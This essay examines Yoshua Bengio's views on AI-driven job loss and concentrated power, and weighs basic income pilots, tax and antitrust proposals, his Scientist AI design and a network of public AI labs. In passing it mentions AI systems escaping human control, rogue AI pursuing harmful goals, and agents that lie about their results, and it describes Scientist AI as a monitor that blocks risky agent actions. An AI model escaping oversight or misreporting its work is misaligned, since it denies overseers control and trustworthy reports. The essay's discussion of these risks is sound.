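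Political scientists have tried to measure how much the rich influence policy. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government decisions on 1,779 American policy questions. They found that the preferences of the affluent had a substantial effect and those of average citizens had almost none. In 2017, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien looked at the same questions and found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of them. When the two groups disagreed, the rich got their preferred outcome 53% of the time, a much smaller advantage than Bengio's argument suggests.

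His own evidence comes from the AI industry. In 2024 he complained that technology lobbyists were pushing governments, researchers and investors towards "rejecting any kind of governance intervention", according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*. A year later he blamed lobbying for governments' retreat from regulation (Hemmadi, 2025, *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone*). His example was Leading the Future, a US campaign group that Silicon Valley donors launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI.

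The November 2026 midterm elections were a test of that kind of spending. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* reported that AI-industry campaign groups did badly, that groups favouring AI safety did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It also judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the industry's candidates may have lost for other reasons. The elections are good evidence that money cannot reliably win elections, but weaker evidence about lobbying, which can influence details that few voters follow.

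Acemoglu shares Bengio's concern. He wrote that AI leaders' "political influence and wealth have multiplied astronomically in recent years" (quoted in Gans, 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). But Bengio does not seem to think the rich already control government. When Mogilko asked what low-paid service workers should do, his first suggestion was to make sure their governments knew they were unhappy, which would help only if governments still respond to voters.

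### Concentrated power and the other catastrophic risks

In a 2023 essay for the Journal of Democracy, Bengio wrote that a few people controlling superhuman AI would be "a blatant contradiction with the very principle of democracy", as quoted in the journal's *AI's High-Stakes Risks for Democracy*. Democracy Digest's *How democracy can defend humanity against AI's catastrophic outcomes* reports that he takes the essence of democracy to be that everyone has a voice, which requires decentralised power with checks and balances. The last step of his argument, that such concentrated control is undemocratic, follows from this definition. The dispute is over whether wealth from AI could turn into power that escapes those checks.

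Democracies have survived extreme wealth before. American industrialists of the late nineteenth century were very rich, yet the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. At that time, though, industrialists still needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them, and that AI could end this dependence. If they are right, displacement could weaken democracy without anyone buying an election, because a strike has no force when machines can do the work. This argument seems stronger than the one about campaign money, although it assumes much more capable AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho describes a similar collapse of democratic institutions and treats it as a tail risk, meaning an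 unlikely but very damaging outcome.

Bengio, like Athey and Scott Morton, contributed to Stanford's Digitalist Papers. His paper, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), warns of concentrated power and two other dangers, which its abstract names as "destructive chaos from weak actors" and AI systems that escape human control. Weak actors are people such as terrorists, who could do far more damage with AI than without it. He argues that countries should manage very powerful AI as a global public good because the risks are global.

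This list includes unemployment and inequality as one route to concentrated power, among others, rather than as separate items. In June 2026 Bengio told the Italian broadcaster Rai that governments could use AI to dominate society, and asked viewers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with today's AI. A dictator with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons could dominate society without any fall in labour's share of income. Most of Bengio's fear about power would therefore still apply even if economists proved him wrong about wages.

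Measures against one of these dangers can worsen another. Downloadable models spread economic power, but they also give weak actors tools that nobody can take back. Restricting access can limit misuse but concentrate power. When Acemoglu proposed confining AI to safe uses, the economist Joshua Gans objected that this "puts experimentation in the hands of the few" (in Gans's collection of their exchange). In his abstract, Bengio names both dangers but does not say how much concentration he would accept to prevent misuse.

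In 2017 he had suggested that greater equality would help with both. He told Conn that one of the greatest dangers was people using AI irresponsibly or "for their personal gain", and that this risk was "much greater" in societies with a lot of violence and inequality. He therefore thought that making AI benefit everyone was central to safety. Pablo Fajnzylber, Daniel Lederman and Norman Loayza found in 2002 that more unequal countries tend to have more murders and robberies, which supports his argument as it applies to everyday crime.

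By contrast, Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková found in 2003 that terrorism had little connection to poverty. The Hezbollah fighters they studied were, if anything, better educated and less poor than other Lebanese. Catastrophic misuse might take only one skilled person with a grievance, and an equal society can produce that person too. Greater equality might reduce the number of people who want to do harm, but controls on what they can do would still be needed.

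### Countries without the strongest AI

Bengio applies the same reasoning to countries. In the 2025 Montreal keynote that BetaKit covered, he said Canadian companies would very probably "lose out" if the US and China had the strongest AI and Canada had nothing to match it. That October, according to Hemmadi, Bengio called AI "a game of power" and said that if Canada could not compete, its firms could be wiped out and its democracy weakened.

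A Canadian company can rent an American AI model or download a Chinese one, so it doesn't need a Canadian model any more than it needs a Canadian computer chip. Bengio's warning is most convincing if the leading developers keep their best models for themselves, charge foreigners more, or start competing with their own customers. Governments could also cut off access during a dispute. Otherwise Canadian firms might do well with foreign AI, although some of their profits would go abroad.

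Bengio also thinks it would be a "huge mistake" to conclude that other countries cannot catch up. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* supports this view, estimating that Europe and similar countries could probably build leading models within a few years if they pooled their computing power, though keeping up would take much more investment. It also says 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who left for American companies and may not want to return.

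Poorer countries have fewer options. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect AI to do the most harm where state institutions are weak and the economy depends on labour-intensive work. Many of these countries have grown by selling cheap labour abroad, through clothing factories and, in India and the Philippines, call centres. If AI answers calls for less than a worker in Manila earns, the work leaves the country and the profits go to owners elsewhere. The Philippine government cannot easily tax those owners, and an American safety net would not cover the workers who lost their jobs.

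## What he proposes: income support, taxation, antitrust and a different direction for AI

Bengio has suggested that governments could share out the income that machines produce, through cash payments, taxes and competition law, or change which machines get built. Most of what he has said about sharing income dates from 2018 and 2023 and fills only a few sentences. He has spent far more time on the second idea, first in a 2023 plan for public laboratories and then at LawZero.

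### Basic income and the pilots he asked for

In Packt Publishing's 2018 book of interviews, Martin Ford asked Bengio whether a basic income would be a good solution if AI eliminated many jobs. Bengio said it "could work" and called it "crazy" to assume that people who don't work shouldn't have an income. He thought governments should look at what worked best for the economy and people's happiness, and said "we can do pilot experiments to answer those questions". He didn't name an amount, and said society could look after the people left behind in many other ways.

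Finland and Ontario, the province next to Bengio's own, were running pilots that year. OpenResearch, an American nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, has since run another. The German charity Mein Grundeinkommen has also run one, working with the research institute DIW Berlin.

| Trial | Who received money | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in the second year |
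| Ontario, 2017–2019 | About 4,000 people on low incomes | Up to C$16,989 a year for a single person, minus half of earnings | Unknown, because the government cancelled the pilot |
| OpenResearch, Illinois and Texas, 2020–2023 | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month for three years | About 1.3 fewer hours a week, and two percentage points fewer people in the labour market |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | 122 people living alone, aged 21 to 40 | €1,200 a month for three years | No measurable change from about 40 hours a week |

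The OpenResearch trial is the most informative about work, because it was large and researchers assigned the money at random. Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported in 2024 that, compared with people who got only $50 a month, recipients' other income fell by about $1,500 a year, or about 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. Recipients were less stressed in the first year, but this soon faded. In Germany, recipients remained more satisfied with their lives and saved more, but the group of 122 was too small to rule out a modest effect on working hours.

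Finland's trial tested something slightly different, because the €560 replaced an unemployment benefit of about the same size and people could keep it after finding a job. This made working pay much better, yet employment didn't change in the first year. The small rise in the second year is hard to interpret because the government tightened the benefit rules for other unemployed people at the same time.

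Ontario's new government announced in July 2018 that it would end the province's three-year pilot early, so researchers never completed the planned evaluation. A later survey of 217 former recipients found that most of those who had jobs before the payments kept working. The survey had no comparison group, and people who liked the programme may have been more likely to answer.

On the whole, these trials are good evidence against the fear that people will stop working if they get free money. But Bengio expects employers to stop needing workers, which is a different problem. Trials in an economy with plenty of jobs can't show how people would live on a basic income when there is no work, or whether cash makes up for losing a career. The trials were also temporary, and people who know the money will stop after three years have a good reason to keep their jobs.

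A small trial also cannot show what happens to wages and rents when everyone gets a payment. Alaska offers some evidence, since it has paid nearly all its residents an annual dividend from an oil-wealth fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. But the dividend is too little to live on. The Stanford philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, quoted in Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, defines a basic income as cash at a "sufficiently high level to enable a life free from economic insecurity". By that standard, even OpenResearch's $1,000 a month falls short in most American cities.

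### Paying for it

Donors or governments outside the trial group paid for all these experiments. Sending $1,000 a month to each of America's roughly 270 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, around 60% of what the federal government collected in 2025. The net cost would be smaller, because many people would pay the money back in higher taxes, but the policy would still require an enormous change in the tax system.

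A negative income tax is cheaper. It pays the full amount to people with no earnings and less to everyone else:

payment = guaranteed income − (reduction rate × earnings)

Ontario used this design, with a guarantee of C$16,989 and a reduction rate of 50%. Someone who earned C$10,000 would get C$11,989, and someone who earned more than about C$34,000 would get nothing. In 2018 Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that a national version would cost C$76 billion a year, or about C$43 billion after savings on other programmes. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, also recommends a negative income tax as the central policy in a gradual response to AI. It compared 24 policies using an automated system of AI agents, so the reliability of its ranking depends on that system's assumptions.

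The saving depends on most people having jobs. Every million Canadians who lost all their earnings would add as much as C$17 billion to the cost, and they would also stop paying income tax. If machines did nearly all the work, a negative income tax would cost almost as much as a basic income. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* notes that governments generally tax labour more heavily, and more effectively, than capital. Unless governments found a way to tax the machines' owners, they would face the shortfall that Korinek and Lockwood describe.

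Faster growth would reduce the problem. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, Tabarrok (2026) calculates how far labour's share of income could fall over ten years before workers as a group became worse off than without AI. If AI raises annual growth per person from 2% to 5%, the share can fall from 60% to about 45%. If growth reached 10%, by the same arithmetic, it could fall to about 28%. But these are totals for all workers. A bookkeeper who loses a job gains nothing from a colleague's raise, so some redistribution would be necessary even if Tabarrok is right.

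Governments can start helping with the systems they already have. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that societies already know how to support people without work, and that more productive technology makes it easier. At any given time, most Americans have no job because they are children, retired, carers or otherwise outside paid work. Jean (2026), chief economist of the Canadian financial group Desjardins, calls basic income "still a utopian response to AI" in the commentary *Universal Basic Income*. In a June 2024 article, the IMF recommended more generous unemployment insurance, which gives people time to find work that suits them, and broader assistance for those who stay unemployed. This is probably the best policy while displacement is partial and other jobs are available. It also fits Bengio's argument that countries should have built their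 safety nets sooner during the Industrial Revolution.

Several AI leaders now say more about basic income than Bengio does. Geoffrey Hinton champions it, according to Policy Magazine's *How AI Can Help Boost Wealth and Share It More Fairly*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a proposal in June 2026 for what governments could do if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. They could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. Altman has moved away from cash alone and now prefers to give citizens a stake in AI through public wealth funds or a share of computing power, according to Knight (2026) in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. Alaska's dividend is a small version of the public fund, and it has an advantage over a tax on wages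 because its income doesn't depend on people having jobs.

### Taxes and antitrust

Bengio gave his clearest answer on taxes in 2023, when Information Age asked him how governments should support the long-term unemployed and suggested taxing large companies' productivity gains from AI. He didn't think it made economic sense "to only tax the AI productivity gains". He wanted governments to strengthen antitrust law "and actually apply" it. He also wanted them to raise more tax to redistribute wealth, in a way that preserved the ability to innovate and didn't explicitly target the AI industry. He didn't give a rate or say whether the money should come from profits, wealth or high incomes.

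The IMF took a similar position a year later, arguing that a special tax on AI would slow investment, reduce productivity gains and be hard to administer. It preferred higher taxes on capital income in general and suggested a supplementary tax on excess profits. Once AI is part of ordinary software, a tax office would have to decide how much of a program such as a spreadsheet counts as AI.

It is also hard to predict who will profit from AI. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* objects to taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for their services. If AI becomes a cheap commodity, the profits might go to companies that own valuable data instead. A company that automates its helpline with a free Chinese model would pay little under a tax on AI developers, but it would pay a general tax on profits.

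The case for taxing automation starts with existing taxes, which can favour machines over workers. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%. Suppose a bookkeeper costs an employer $50,000, including $12,500 in tax, and replacement software costs $45,000, including $2,250 in tax. The employer saves $5,000 by switching, but the government loses $10,250 in tax. Without the taxes, the bookkeeper would cost $37,500 and the software $42,750, so the employer would keep the bookkeeper.

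This is a strong argument against subsidising automation, but a government could act on it without a tax on AI. It could tax labour less and all kinds of capital more, which is close to what Bengio wants. The IMF likewise suggests that countries reconsider tax breaks for companies that buy software and computers.

In "The AI Layoff Trap" (2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argue for a Pigovian tax, which charges people for harm they impose on others. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, summarises their claim that companies are in an automation race they can't stop even when they know it will hurt them. They reason that a company keeps all the savings when it replaces a worker, but the worker's lost spending hurts many other companies too, so each company automates more than they would all choose together. The tax would make companies take account of that lost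 spending. The argument is weaker if shareholders spend or invest their gains, or if governments use broad taxes to give displaced workers money to spend.

Politicians may still prefer a special tax because it is easier to explain. Senator Warren's office wrote in *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026), "It's time to tax AI and invest in people." Bengio's broader approach has better economic support, but he has never turned it into a policy that a legislature could vote on.

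In 2017 Bengio told Axios that governments should enforce existing antitrust law, and in 2023 he also wanted to strengthen it. Enforcement can be very slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024, but a year later the judge refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser. By then, AI chatbots had started to change how people search.

Competition also does little for the workers AI replaces, and it can push employers to automate sooner. Bengio blames competition between AI developers for making them cut corners on safety, so more antitrust enforcement could reduce the concentration of wealth but worsen the safety problem.

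He seems to have lost interest in the details of redistribution since then. He proposed no tax or payment when Mogilko interviewed him in January 2026, or in the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Yoshua Bengio* (2025), an interview for public servants. In the 2025 interview, he asked what Canada would do if foreign companies kept the benefits of AI while "we just end up with people who are unemployed". There is no sign that he changed his mind about basic income or broad taxation.

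Any national tax plan is vulnerable to foreign retaliation. An English summary of his January 2026 interview with the French journalist HugoDécrypte attributes to him a scenario in which Donald Trump threatens to cut off a country's access to AI if it taxes American technology companies. Trump had already put similar pressure on Canada, which dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after he broke off trade talks over it.

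### Building AI for science before jobs

Bengio also proposes building a different kind of AI. At the World Summit AI conference in Montreal in April 2025, he said developers should prioritise safety and "beneficial scientific advances". BetaKit paraphrased him as contrasting these goals with replacing jobs. He drew the contrast himself that October, when he told the Canada School of Public Service that advancing science is not necessarily profitable, whereas "it is more profitable to take jobs", according to its English transcript. He therefore wanted governments to fund research that markets neglect, such as medicine and tools for checking facts.

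He is right that companies have less incentive to use AI for science and medicine, but he overstates how much they neglect this work. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Still, a company can sell an AI customer service agent next month, while a new drug may take ten years to develop and then fail. Basic science also benefits competitors who did not pay for it, which is the usual economic argument for public funding.

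Public money for medical AI would add useful research, but it would not stop private companies from automating offices. AI for science can replace workers too. If AI designs experiments and interprets the results, a laboratory might need fewer assistants, or might run many more experiments with the same staff.

Scientist AI is Bengio's technical version of this change of direction. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, says developers would label their training text to separate established facts, such as mathematical proofs, from things that people merely said. The AI would learn to explain why people made those statements, and then estimate how likely a claim is to be true. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, it should conclude that they are mistaken. Wiblin compares it to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather it predicts.

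The first use of Scientist AI would be to supervise AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and other software could block the action if that chance was too high. Scientist AI could still be used to save labour. A system with no goals can estimate whether an X-ray shows a fracture or an insurance claim is fraudulent, and an employer can then cut the staff who used to make those judgments.

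The original version would probably replace fewer people than an agent would, since it lacks the autonomy and goals that Bengio, in his GZERO Media interview, called necessary for taking over jobs. But he told Wiblin that he was also designing an agent based on Scientist AI, because agents were what the world wanted. The method is simple in outline. For each possible action, the system would estimate

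P(the action achieves the user's goal and stays safe)

and then choose an action with a high probability. An agent like this could answer customer complaints or keep a company's accounts. It might even displace workers faster than today's agents, since employers have good reason not to hand a whole job to an AI that lies about its results. Bengio also thinks it could be more capable than current models. If he succeeds, Scientist AI will make automation safer, but there is little reason to expect less of it.

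Nobody yet knows whether the design works at full scale. Bengio had not published his mathematical argument when he spoke to Wiblin. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but building a model as large as the leading companies' would cost billions. According to the podcast's summary, critics argue that the design might arrive too late to matter.

### A network of public laboratories

Bengio first set out his plan for who should build powerful AI in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the Journal of Democracy. He proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories. Their one mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI, meaning powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person gave it those goals. Their rules would forbid them from using AI to achieve economic or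 military dominance.

The plan calls for several laboratories so that if one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others would have systems of similar strength. An international body would set common standards and might pool computing power, and a link to the United Nations would help protect poorer countries' interests. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, on his website, Bengio says the plan depends on avoiding too much economic, political or military power in one place. He recognised that licensing AI developers or restricting open models could concentrate power in this way, and the network is his attempt to limit access without handing control to a few companies.

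The plan would do less for displaced workers. Laboratories would share safe discoveries, such as medical ones, with universities and companies so that everyone could benefit. But a company could use a shared discovery to cut jobs and keep the profits unless governments taxed them. The 2023 essay mentions workers only briefly, as one of the groups that could lose from concentrated power.

Secrecy is another problem. Bengio compared public AI research to physics when he spoke to the Canada School of Public Service, and the obvious model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's founding agreement requires it to publish its results, but the laboratories Bengio proposes would keep much of their work secret so that criminals and rogue AI could not learn from it. Voters would have to trust a small group of officials and scientists to check some of the most powerful technology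 in the world, which fits poorly with the aim of spreading power.

By April 2026 he had broadened this idea. He told Wiblin that he wanted a coalition of countries to develop advanced AI safely, promise not to use it to dominate others, and share the benefits. He said Canada, Britain and the European Union could take part, and might overtake the leading companies by specialising in safety. According to the summary of the HugoDécrypte interview, he also saw European AI as insurance against losing access to American models.

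This is hard to reconcile with his wish to put science before job replacement. In the same interview, he imagined American AI that let a company halve its staff, while a European rival's AI let it cut only 10%. The European company would fail. To prevent this, a coalition would need AI equally good at replacing workers, and would then have to share the proceeds with the workers who were replaced.

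### Advice to workers and voters

Bengio first advised low-paid service workers to press their governments. When Mogilko asked what they could do for themselves, he suggested moving into work that was "either more physical or more like relational", according to The Singju Post's transcript. He expects robots to do physical jobs eventually, so this advice is for the next few years.

Retraining may help an individual, but it can't help everyone at once. If a million call-centre workers trained as carers, they would compete for the same jobs and push down pay. Care work is already poorly paid. American home health and personal care aides earned a median of about $35,000 a year in 2024. Changing occupation also takes money and time. The IMF recommends training for particular industries, and a 2022 review by Lawrence Katz and colleagues found that the best American programmes of this kind raised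 participants' earnings by 14% to 39% in the following year. Those programmes chose applicants carefully and trained them for jobs that employers were trying to fill, so they would work less well if jobs became scarce.

Bengio would encourage his grandson, then four, to go to college, but he does not want to choose a career for him. He thinks education is mostly about understanding oneself, other people and society, which citizens will need to do to make wise decisions about AI and avoid being "swayed by wrong beliefs". Newser quotes an even less vocational answer he gave on Steven Bartlett's podcast: "Work on the beautiful human being that you can become." This is sensible advice about how to live, but it doesn't address how people will earn a living.

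His belief in public pressure also explains why he supports the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Bengio and Hinton were among the first to sign it. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement lists "human economic obsolescence" among its concerns, so people could reasonably refuse consent because of superintelligence's effect on jobs.

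The second condition would give workers a say that antitrust cases and tax laws don't. But the statement doesn't specify whether a referendum, an opinion poll or a parliamentary vote would measure public support, or which countries' publics would count. An American majority could approve a system that destroyed jobs in Manila. Much of the displacement Bengio expects could still happen under the ban, because AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to do work such as running a call centre.
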